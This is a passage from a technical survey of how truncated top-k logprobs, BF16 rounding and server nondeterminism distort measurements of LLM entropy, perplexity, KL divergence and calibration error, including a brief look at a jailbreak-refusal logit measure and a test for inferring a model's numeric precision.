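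Other studies found much less missing mass. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) examined 120 positions from a frontier model's API, again with 20 returned tokens, and found an average missing mass of 0.022 percent. With a vocabulary of 200,000, that would limit the tail's average contribution to about 0.005 nats. Moslonka and colleagues generated 180,000 tokens with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found a median missing mass below 0.01 percent with only ten returned tokens.

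A low median is compatible with Sneiderman's result because it describes only the better half of the positions. An average can also hide large losses at some positions. If 80 positions in a text lose 0.1 percent each and 20 lose 5 percent, the average loss is only 1.08 percent, but the tail could add as much as 0.76 nats to the entropy at each of the 20 uncertain positions.

In a poem in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, the amount of probability missing from the list of top tokens varies by position. After "Bene", the model completed the word "Beneath" with a logprob of 0.000000, and the next candidate had a logprob of −23.4, so the list left out practically nothing. A line later, after "Whispers of forgotten dreams", the probabilities of the 20 listed tokens added up to only 0.945. Those tokens contribute 2.17 nats to the entropy at that position, but the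 true entropy is between 2.48 and 3.00 nats if the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens.

This unevenness weakens an argument in *HALT*. Because the top 20 tokens held 95 to 99.7 percent of the probability across 12 models, *HALT* concludes that entropy computed from them closely approximates the full value. But its detector relies on the idea that signs of a false statement cluster in short bursts of uncertainty, where the top 20 tokens are likely to hold the smallest share of the probability.

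The detector can still work well. Its macro-F1 score (maximum 1) for telling true from false statements rose from 0.593 with one logprob per position to 0.661 with 15 and 0.670 with 20. Truncated values don't have to equal the true entropy when a classifier is trained and used on values truncated in the same way, but they do when someone publishes them as a measurement of entropy.

### Perplexity and floor values

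Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t)\Big)$$

where each probability is conditional on the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. The formula uses only the tokens in the text, so truncation does no harm as long as the API returns the logprob of every one of them. Bao and colleagues relied on older completion APIs that did so, whether or not the token was among the likeliest.

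Newer APIs may not report the logprob of every token the model generates. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its chat API, the API reports a token's logprob only if the token is among the 20 likeliest, and otherwise returns −9999.0. In the forum poem, the model wrote "are" after "Whispers of forgotten dreams", and the API reported a logprob of −9999. Taken literally, that would mean a probability with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. The 20th token on the list had a logprob of −5.77, so we can conclude only that "are" had a probability of at most 0.0031.

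A single such value can decide the result. Consider a text of 100 tokens in which 99 have an average logprob of −1 and the API does not return the last one, whose true logprob is −7:

| Value used for the missing token | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (token left out) | 2.72 |
| −7 (true value) | 2.89 |
| −10 | 2.97 |
| −20 | 3.29 |
| −9999 | $7\times10^{43}$ |

Leaving out the missing tokens makes the perplexity too low, because they are the ones the model predicted worst. Substituting a floor value can make it too high or too low, and the floor matters more as the share of missing tokens grows. When *HALT* ran existing texts through a model, 2.07 percent of the tokens fell outside the 19 most likely alternatives. Its software returned their logprobs anyway, but an evaluator without them would have had to choose a floor, and lowering it from −10 to −20 would raise the perplexity by 23 percent.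 With a floor of −9999, the average logprob depends almost entirely on how many tokens are missing.

The list gives a lower limit on perplexity. A missing token's probability cannot exceed the smaller of $p_{(k)}$ and $M$, so the evaluator can compute the limit by using the logarithm of that value as each missing token's logprob. There is no upper limit, since the true probability could be arbitrarily small.

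*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy on text it generates with its log loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on human text. The two should be equal, but in models without instruction training the entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. An outsider who repeated this with 20 logprobs and dropped the rest of the distribution would underestimate the entropy and make such a model look better calibrated. Leaving out human-text tokens whose logprobs were not returned would lower the log loss and widen the gap, so the net error could have either sign.

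### Words that rarely reach the list

If a word is not on the list, its probability is at most $p_{(k)}$, which is 0.001 in the entropy example. This bound is precise enough for estimating the total probability that the model's next token is one of a few refusal words, but not for estimating the word's logprob, which could be −7 or −20.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends on such logarithms to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. At each step of the answer, the measure is the average logit of words that signal compliance, such as "Sure", minus the average for words that signal refusal, such as "Sorry". Each average gives equal weight to the ten highest-scoring tokens in its word list, however unlikely they are.

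Park and colleagues also simulated what an outsider would see. They took the full logits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 60 answers to each of three types of jailbreak, kept only the top $k$ at every step and recalculated the measure from the listed words that remained. With $k = 20$, only 2 to 3 percent of the refusal tokens survived. The truncated measure's correlation with the full one was between −0.12 and −0.01, and the two agreed on whether compliance or refusal was ahead in only 52 to 58 percent of steps, which is little better than chance.

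Lengthening the list to 200 tokens raised the correlation to 0.47 for one type of jailbreak but only to 0.04 for another, in which the attacker adds a string of optimized characters to the prompt. Park and colleagues conclude that their measure needs either the full logits or the logprobs of the specific words. A measure that summed the words' probabilities would be much less sensitive to truncation, but it would also discard the early, faint signs of refusal that they wanted to observe.

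### Divergence between two models

An auditor may want to know whether a company is serving the same model as a set of published weights. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{V}P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Khanbayov and Kurban give an example in which renormalization hides the whole difference between two models. The vocabulary has 12 tokens, and the comparison uses only the first model's top four, which hold 80 percent of the first model's probability but 40 percent of the second's. Both models divide the probability among these four in the same proportions (50, 25, 15 and 10 percent), so their divergence after renormalization is zero, although it is 0.335 nats over the full vocabulary.

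Dropping the tail gives 0.555 nats in this example, which is too high. With the two models in the opposite order, it gives −0.277, although the true value is 0.382 and a divergence cannot be negative. Adding an "other" token gives the right answer in both directions, but only because the two models divide the tail's probability among its tokens in the same proportions.

The "other" token generally makes the divergence estimate too low. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the shortfall equals the first model's missing mass multiplied by the divergence between the two tails. This product is small when the tails are similar, but it can be large if one model assigns relatively high probability to rare tokens that the other gives almost none. Evaluators cannot rule this out from the returned lists. Renormalization usually gives an underestimate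 too, but its result can be up to $1/(1-M)$ times the true divergence, for instance when the models differ only within the returned tokens.

If the auditor has only an API list for each model, the two lists may contain different tokens. A token on only one list has a known probability under one model but only an upper limit under the other. Inserting a floor value for the missing probability has the same effect as it does on perplexity.

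### Why more data does not remove the bias

Engineers face the same problem in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Storing the teacher's full output would take too much space, so engineers often keep only the $k$ largest probabilities for each token. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

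At any single position, the top $k$ are the best approximation that $k$ values can give. But the errors do not cancel over many positions, because the approximation always puts too much probability on the likely tokens and none on the rest. In one set of experiments, the teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, and students that learned from its full output had an ECE of 0.7 percent. ECE rose to 3.2 percent with the top 25 tokens and 7.7 percent with the top 5. For students that learned from the top 50, adding an "other" token reduced ECE from 2.2 to 0.4 percent, but they still predicted text slightly worse than students with the full output. The size of these effects is specific to training, but an evaluator who estimates average entropy from the top $k$ also has a bias that more positions will not remove.

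Anshumann and colleagues avoid the bias by sampling tokens from the teacher's distribution, which occasionally includes tokens from the tail. Each position's estimate is noisier, but the noise averages out. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, ECE was 0.8 percent, close to the result with the full output.

An API's response already contains one random draw, the token the model generated. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, combine that draw with the top-$k$ list to correct for the missing tail. Applied to entropy, with $x$ as the generated token, the idea gives

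$$\hat H=H_k-\mathbf 1[x\text{ is not on the list}]\,\ln p(x)$$

On average, the second term equals the tail's contribution, so the estimate is unbiased if the model samples at temperature 1 without a cutoff. With a missing mass of 0.0115, the second term applies at only about one position in 87, where it adds at least 6.9 nats, so the evaluator needs many positions for a stable average. Yang and colleagues reduce the equivalent noise in distillation by adding a predicted tail contribution at every position and using the generated token only to correct the prediction.

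The method needs the true logprob of the generated token when that token is not among the top $k$. vLLM, the software *HALT* used, returns this value. When the list is 20 tokens long, OpenAI's chat API replaces it with −9999 whenever the correction would apply.

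## Rounding of logits and probabilities

Rounding changes the scores of the tokens that remain in an API's response after truncation. Many models compute their logits in a number format so coarse that a probability can jump from 0.500 to 0.531 with no value in between. The change to any single score is small and easy to bound, but the effect on measured calibration is harder to predict, because rounding can make a badly calibrated model look almost perfectly calibrated.

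### The spacing of floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that fills in the digits. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 23 bits for the fraction. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, covers about the same range in half the memory but has only seven. Those seven bits divide the interval from one power of two to the next into 128 equal steps, so the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers is

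$$h=2^{e-7}\quad\text{for}\quad 2^e\le|z|<2^{e+1}$$

The step between adjacent representable values is 0.0078 for logits between 1 and 2, and 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 19 open-weight models and found steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, which correspond to logits between 8 and 64.

Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "No" a logit of 20 each, so each has half of their combined probability. The next BF16 number is 20.125. If "Yes" moves there, its odds against "No" rise by a factor of $e^{0.125}$, or about 13 percent, and its share goes from 0.500 to 0.531. One more step takes it to 0.562. The jumps shrink as the model becomes more confident (the value after 0.953 is 0.958), but as long as both logits lie between 16 and 32, the share can take only 37 values from 0.5 to 0.99. Other formats have very different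 steps:

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Step between 16 and 32 | Next share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 0.5000005 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0156 | 0.504 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 2 | 0.881 |

A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Llama-3 70b* came across this grid when asking the model whether a topic title suited each of about 100 sentences. Perhaps ten different sentences would get exactly the same probability, such as 0.5621765, which is the share "Yes" has when its logit is 0.25 above that of "No". A version of the model with compressed weights seemed to give continuous values. A plausible explanation is that it computed its logits in FP16, whose steps are eight times smaller.

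Exact ties are also common. Felicio found that the two most likely tokens had identical BF16 logits at 0.15 to 6.21 percent of positions, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16 percent. To study how close the top two logits really were, Felicio had to recompute the models' final layer in FP32.

An evaluator cannot tell from the probabilities alone how coarsely the logits were rounded. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the exact probabilities unchanged but can move the logits to a range where representable numbers are farther apart. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) gives an extreme example. Logits of 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits moves them to a range where BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so both round to −1,024 and both probabilities become 0.5.

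### Recovering the grid from 20 logprobs

The logprobs in an API's response rarely look rounded. Software converts logits to logprobs by subtracting $w=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which it usually computes in FP32. Because FP32 is more precise than BF16, the subtraction shifts the logits off the BF16 grid, but it shifts them all by the same amount, so the differences between logprobs stay on the grid. In OpenAI's tutorial, the logprobs of "Art" and "Sports" for the tennis player's headline were −0.0281 and −4.278, which differ by 4.25, or 34 steps of 0.125.

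*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) turns this regularity into a test. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. If the model's logits are in BF16, the logit behind the first logprob must be one of them, which leaves at most 65,536 candidates for $w$. The program adds each candidate to the other 19 logprobs and discards it if any sum is not a BF16 number, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for errors in FP32 arithmetic. If any candidate survives, the logits fit the format. The program tries the coarsest format first because a number that fits a coarse grid usually fits the finer ones too. If no format fits, it reports FP32.

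One response, for example, contained these five logprobs, and $w=3.137399$ turns all of them into BF16 numbers:

| Logprob | Logprob plus $w$ |
|---|---|
| −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| −2.828806 | 0.30859375 |
| −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

The test identifies the format more reliably than it identifies the logits. In this example, adding 1/64 to $w$ gives five other numbers that BF16 can also represent, so an evaluator cannot be sure which set the model computed.

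Zhang and colleagues validated the method on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model that computes in FP32, by rounding its logits to each format and running the test on 100 prompts. The main errors involved the two versions of FP8, which have two and three bits for the fraction. The test mistook the finer version for the coarser one in 11 percent of cases, because some shift of the logits happened to fit the coarser grid. They then sent 100 short prompts to each of ten commercial models:

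| Format of the logits | Prompts that agree | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
| BF16 | 100% | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97% | GPT-4o |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones. Twenty logprobs are very unlikely to fit the BF16 grid by chance, but the program reports FP32 whenever no other format fits. A provider that rounds logits to BF16 and then rescales them, applies a penalty or adds noise in FP32 would therefore also be reported as FP32, as would one that uses an unusual format. The test also covers only the numbers that enter the softmax, and a model with FP32 logits may do most of its other calculations in a coarser format.

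The method needs several logprobs from one position, so it cannot work on APIs that report only the generated token. When a model returns a full list, an evaluator can run the method on data already collected for another purpose.

### Rounded logits, rounded reports and quantized weights

If the provider rounds the logits before sampling tokens, the rounding is part of the served model, and an auditor of the product does not need to correct for it. For example, if exact arithmetic would give a token a probability of 0.520 but rounding makes it 0.531, users get that token with probability 0.531.

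Rounding can also affect only the reported values. A provider might sample from precise probabilities but return logprobs rounded to two decimals, or an evaluator might round them when saving. Then $R$ differs from $S$ even for the served model. An evaluator can often tell the two cases apart, because rounding before the softmax puts the differences between logprobs on a grid, while rounding afterward puts the logprobs themselves on one. Rounding to two decimals shifts a logprob by at most 0.005, which changes the probability by at most about 0.5% of its value.

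Someone who wants the scores of exact arithmetic needs a bound on what rounding the logits can do. Let $h$ be the widest step among them. Each logit moves by at most $h/2$. In the worst case one token moves up and all the others move down, which multiplies its odds by $e^h$. Its probability then changes by at most

$$d=\tanh(h/4)\approx h/4$$

With a rounding step of $h=0.125$, rounding can change the confidence between two competing logits by at most about 0.031. If their rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over a step, the average change is about 0.010 when the confidence is near 0.5, and less elsewhere.

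This bound covers only the final rounding. Models also round many intermediate results, and those errors can be larger. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two programs for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different positions in the text. In FP32, every logit matched to within 0.0001. In BF16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed on 8.0 percent of prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds a much smaller effect in TinyLlama-1.1B, where switching from FP16 to BF16 typically moved a logit by about 0.026 and changed none of 100 first tokens. An outsider cannot tell from the logprobs which result better describes a commercial model, so an estimate of what exact arithmetic would give needs a larger margin than $d$.

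Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, changes the model itself. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to FP8 moved the logits by up to about one unit, 16 times the largest error from rounding a logit between 16 and 32 to BF16. Quantization can also have a large effect on calibration. *Bits or permutations* (2026) tests two small models on multiple-choice questions. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 raised ECE from 0.182 to 0.332 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.240 to 0.284 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while its average confidence stayed at 0.68. With 8-bit weights, its ECE was practically unchanged.

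Other models become less confident when their weights are stored in fewer bits. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds slightly lower average confidence in most 4-bit models, with a drop of 13 percent for LLaMA-2-7B on a dataset about toxic language. According to the literature review in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the severity of the shift varies between model families. No single correction could therefore convert a quantized model's scores into those of the original. An auditor of the served model should use the quantized scores uncorrected, because users get the quantized version.

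### The effect on calibration error

Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without bins, the calibration error of a score is the average gap between the score and the share of correct answers among items with that score:

$$C(S)=\mathbb E\,\big|\,\mathbb E[Y\mid S]-S\,\big|$$

Suppose rounding moves no score by more than $d$, and the reported score carries no information about correctness that the true score lacks. The second condition always holds when $R$ is simply $S$ rounded. It is also plausible when a system rounds each logit separately, since the direction in which a logit rounds should have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Then

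$$\mathbb E[Y\mid R]-R=\mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[Y\mid S]-S)+(S-R)\,\big|\,R\big]$$

The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, and $|S-R|$ is at most $d$. Taking absolute values and averaging over all items gives

$$C(R)\le C(S)+d$$

On a BF16 grid with steps of 0.125, rounding can therefore add at most 0.031 to the calibration error. It can remove far more. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions with two true scores, which both round to the same value:

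| Group | Answers | True score | Share correct | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.531 |
| B | 100 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.531 |

The model is underconfident by 0.20 in group A and overconfident by 0.20 in group B, so its calibration error is 0.20. After rounding, all 200 answers have a score of 0.531 and 53 percent of them are correct, which gives a calibration error of 0.001.

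Such a cancellation requires both underconfidence and overconfidence among scores that round to the same value. If a model is overconfident throughout, as many chat models are, nothing cancels and the two calibration errors differ by at most $d$. A sharp reversal between 0.52 and 0.54 would also be unusual in real data. Coarser rounding makes reversals more likely because each reported value covers a wider range of true scores. Rounding to one decimal, for example, merges everything from 0.65 to 0.75 into 0.7.

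Binning hides calibration error in the same way as rounding. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that replacing each score with the average of its bin never raises the calibration error, and that for any set of bins, there are data for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment with an image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. An evaluator with precise scores can check for this by using more bins, but if the API has already rounded the scores, more bins cannot separate answers that share a rounded value.

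Rounding differs from their binning in that it replaces scores with a point on the grid instead of the average of those scores, so it can also raise the error by up to $d$.

Rounding distorts the Brier score less than the calibration error. In the example, the Brier score falls only from 0.253 to 0.249, while the calibration error almost vanishes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits such scores into three parts that explain the difference: miscalibration, the information lost when a score gives the same value to items with different chances of being correct, and the uncertainty that the available information cannot remove. Before rounding, miscalibration contributes 0.040 to the Brier score. Rounding removes almost all of that but adds 0.036 in lost information. Recalibration, which maps each reported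 score to a better one, cannot recover this information, because groups A and B now have the same score.

### Scores on the edge of a bin

Evaluators usually bin scores even when the scores are already rounded, so they need a rule for scores that fall exactly on a bin edge. Kumar and colleagues assign them to the lower bin, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) assigns them to the upper one. With continuous scores the choice hardly matters, because almost no item lands on an edge. On a BF16 grid, however, every tie between "Yes" and "No" gives a score of exactly 0.5, which is an edge whenever the number of equal-width bins is even.

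Suppose the score is the probability of "Yes", and three neighboring values on the grid have 100 items each:

| Score | Share for which "Yes" is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | 0.27 | −0.199 |
| 0.500 | 0.70 | +0.200 |
| 0.531 | 0.73 | +0.199 |

With ten bins, if values on a bin edge go into the lower bin, the items at 0.469 and 0.500 share a bin, their errors cancel, and ECE is 0.067. If edge values go into the upper bin, the items at 0.500 join those at 0.531, whose errors have the same sign, and ECE is 0.199 for the same model and answers. Rounding probabilities to two decimals makes this problem more common, because about one in ten possible values then falls on an edge.

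Even when no scores fall on bin edges, ECE depends on the number of bins if a few values are very common. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. It was 0.051 with 10 bins holding equal numbers of items. BF16 logits produce many more distinct scores than stated confidence does, so the effect on logprobs should normally be smaller.

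When there are few distinct scores and many items at each, evaluators can avoid choosing bin boundaries by treating each distinct score as its own bin. In the example above, this gives 0.199. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that using 9, 10 or 11 bins produces drastically different reliability diagrams for the same rain forecasts in Niger. It proposes a method that is more stable when some scores have few items. The method fits the share of correct outcomes with a curve that can rise or stay level as the score rises, but never fall, and each level stretch serves as a bin. The evaluator doesn't have to set bin boundaries, but assuming that the curve never falls can hide errors. In the earlier example with groups A and B, accuracy falls as the score rises, so the method would merge the two groups even if the evaluator had their exact scores.

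### Distance from calibration

ECE is very sensitive to small changes in scores because it compares each exact score with how often the model is right at that score. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. A model assigns 0.5 to two equally common items, one always wrong and one always right, and is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.499 for the wrong one and 0.501 for the right one, ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Rounding both scores to 0.5 brings ECE back down to 0.

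They propose measuring how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated:

$$D(S)=\min_{G\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb E\,|S-G|$$

In the two-item example, moving both scores back to 0.5 requires a shift of 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001. For groups A and B, a score of 0.53 for every answer would be calibrated, and it is 0.01 from both true scores. The distance is therefore at most 0.01 before rounding, when ECE is 0.20, and at most about 0.001 after rounding.

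If rounding moves the scores by an average of $a$, the distance changes by at most $a$. Unlike the bound on ECE, this bound limits both increases and decreases, and it needs no assumption about how the rounding errors relate to correctness. For two BF16 logits between 16 and 32 with evenly spread rounding errors, $a$ is at most about 0.010.

The distance also has drawbacks. By this measure, the model in the example is nearly calibrated, even though answers with a score of 0.52 are right more than twice as often as those with 0.54, which matters to someone who acts on the exact score. Evaluators also cannot compute the distance from scores and outcomes alone, because it depends on which items could receive different scores in the calibrated version. Błasiok and colleagues construct two cases with identical scores and outcomes, but the distance is at most 0.02 in one and at least 0.1 in the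 other.

They offer several substitutes. The simplest is to add the bin width to the binned ECE, which gives an upper limit on the distance. With ten equal bins, an ECE of 0.03 means the distance is at most 0.13. This limit is loose, and narrower bins tighten it only if there are enough items to fill them. They also recommend shifting all the bin edges by the same random amount, so that no score sits on an edge by design.

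Another substitute, smooth calibration error, uses no bins:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(R)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb E\big[w(R)\,(Y-R)\big]$$

Here $w$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. Because $w$ cannot change abruptly, opposite errors at nearly equal scores almost cancel whether or not rounding has merged them. For groups A and B, the measure is 0.002 before rounding and 0.001 after. The measure is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that the scores and outcomes allow. Lane describes a related measure, SmoothECE, which averages the errors of items with similar scores and automatically chooses how similar they must be. Either measure is better than binned ECE for comparing an API that rounds its output with one that does not.

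### Sheppard's corrections

Statisticians have dealt with rounded data since long before computers, for example in tables that group people's heights by the inch. In 1897 William Sheppard showed how to estimate the mean and variance of the original values from grouped ones. If the groups have width $h$, then approximately

$$\mathbb E[S]=\mathbb E[R]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}(R)-\frac{h^2}{12}$$

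The term $h^2/12$ is the variance of an error spread evenly over one step. *A new approach to Sheppard's corrections* (Di Nardo, 2010) gives a formula for correcting higher moments, which are the averages of higher powers of the values.

For BF16 logits with $h=0.125$, the correction is only 0.0013, so if logits vary across items with a standard deviation of 1, rounding raises their variance by about 0.13 percent. The result for the mean is more useful because it implies that rounding errors largely cancel in an average. If a provider rounded logprobs to steps of 0.125, a single value could be off by up to 0.0625, but the average over 1,000 tokens would typically be off by only about 0.001. Perplexity depends on that average, so it would hardly change.

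Corrections for rounding work only if the original values vary smoothly over many rounding steps. *Rounding of continuous random variables and oscillatory asymptotics* explains that the corrections treat rounding as adding independent, uniform noise and ignore small terms that depend on where the rounding grid lies. Logprobs of predictable text don't meet the condition, because many of them lie just below zero. With steps of 0.125, every token with a probability above 0.94 gets a logprob of exactly 0. Rounding raises all of these logprobs, so the average logprob is too high and the perplexity too low.

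The steps must also have equal width. *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020) points out that Sheppard's argument does not extend easily to steps of unequal width. BF16 steps double at every power of two, so an evaluator can apply the correction to logits between 16 and 32 but not to a set that ranges from 4 to 40.

These corrections do not work for calibration error, even when all their conditions hold. They recover the mean and variance of the scores, but calibration depends on how correctness varies with the score within each rounding step. For example, scores spread evenly between 0.516 and 0.547 would have the same mean and variance whether the model was right 53 percent of the time throughout that range, or 72 percent in the lower half and 34 percent in the upper half.

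## Random variation in reported probabilities and how to correct for it

An API can return different logprobs for identical requests because the order in which the provider's machines add numbers changes with the traffic on the server. Rounding alone cannot cause this variation, since rounding a given number always produces the same result. The variation is usually too small to affect calibration. But most endpoints return no logprobs, so many evaluators estimate probabilities by asking a model the same question several times, which adds enough random error to make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

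### Why identical requests give different results

A model computes most of its internal numbers by adding up many products. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

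To save time, servers process requests from many users together in a batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the programs that run on a graphics processing unit (GPU) divide long sums among its processors in ways that depend on the size of the input. A GPU might add 4,000 products in a single sequence for one batch, but compute four sums of 1,000 and then combine them for another. The calculations for the same request can therefore be rounded differently at each layer of the model, depending on which other requests are in the batch.

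Varying load is the main cause of random variation in reported probabilities, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models. The company rejects an older explanation, that the result depends on which processor happens to finish first, and says other types of chip have the same problem.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that load alone can change a model's answers. They varied only the load on SGLang, a program for serving models, and always took the most likely token. The final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They also point out that a server groups its additions differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates the other 50. An evaluator who feeds a finished answer back into a model may therefore get slightly different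 logprobs than the model produced when writing it. When training software recomputed the logprobs of generated text in this way, they matched exactly for only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens.

Some serving programs have a deterministic mode, which fixes the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode produced only one distinct output in each 50-trial test, while the normal mode produced up to 18. Providers have had a reason to leave such modes off, because they can be slow. In tests by Xin and colleagues, deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard settings, although the group's own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Evaluators can turn on a deterministic mode when they run open-weight models, but not when they use a commercial API. The mode makes results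 repeatable but not more accurate, because additions in a fixed order still produce rounding errors.

### How much the probabilities vary

The most detailed measurements come from Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions. For each of the ten most likely tokens at every position, they recorded the range of its probability across the 50 runs (the highest value minus the lowest). About 90 percent of the ranges were below 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1 percent reached 5 points.

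These figures understate the noise in the tokens evaluators care about. About 90 percent of the top-10 probabilities were below 0.1, and many were practically zero, so they had little room to vary. Fu and colleagues found that the variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The logits, by contrast, varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The softmax accounts for the difference. If a token's logit changes by a small amount and the others stay the same, its probability changes in proportion to

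$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

This slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.01 or 0.99. The slope of the logprob is $1-p$, so the logprob of an unlikely token varies almost as much as its logit. When a logit rises by 0.1, the approximate effects are:

| Probability | Change in probability | Change in logprob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
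| 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Evaluators can ignore noise in the reported probabilities of very unlikely tokens when they compute calibration from probabilities, but not when they compare the logprobs of rare words.

Yuan and colleagues report a large fluctuation between two runs of a BF16 model after exactly the same text. In one run, the two most likely tokens were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent. In the other, they were at 46.64 and 46.65 percent. The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, and the second implies a gap of almost zero. The difference is one step between adjacent BF16 values for logits between 16 and 32. The other listed tokens all became 6 to 7 percent more likely, which is what would happen if only the logit of "know" had dropped by one step. Noise in the final logits of a BF16 model therefore seems to come in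 whole steps. With FP32 arithmetic, Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation.

Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. They measured different things, since Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in a batch of fixed size, while Yuan and colleagues also compared different hardware. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with four GPUs than with two. Fu and colleagues used only one and regard their results as a lower bound for larger installations. Commercial models usually run on many GPUs, so evaluators should measure the noise of the API they use rather than rely on a published figure.

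Both groups compared probabilities only up to the point where two runs produced different tokens, so their measurements do not cover what happens afterward. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the answers diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2 percent under FP32. Once two runs diverge, the model is continuing different texts, and the probability of its final answer may change far more than the noise in any single logit would suggest.

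### Drift and deliberate noise

Repeating a request averages out these fluctuations only if the model stays the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider may change behind an endpoint that still appears healthy, including the weights, tokenizer, quantization, serving software and hardware. If such a change shifts a score by 0.05 in March, averaging a thousand requests in April will give a precise score that is still 0.05 away from February's.

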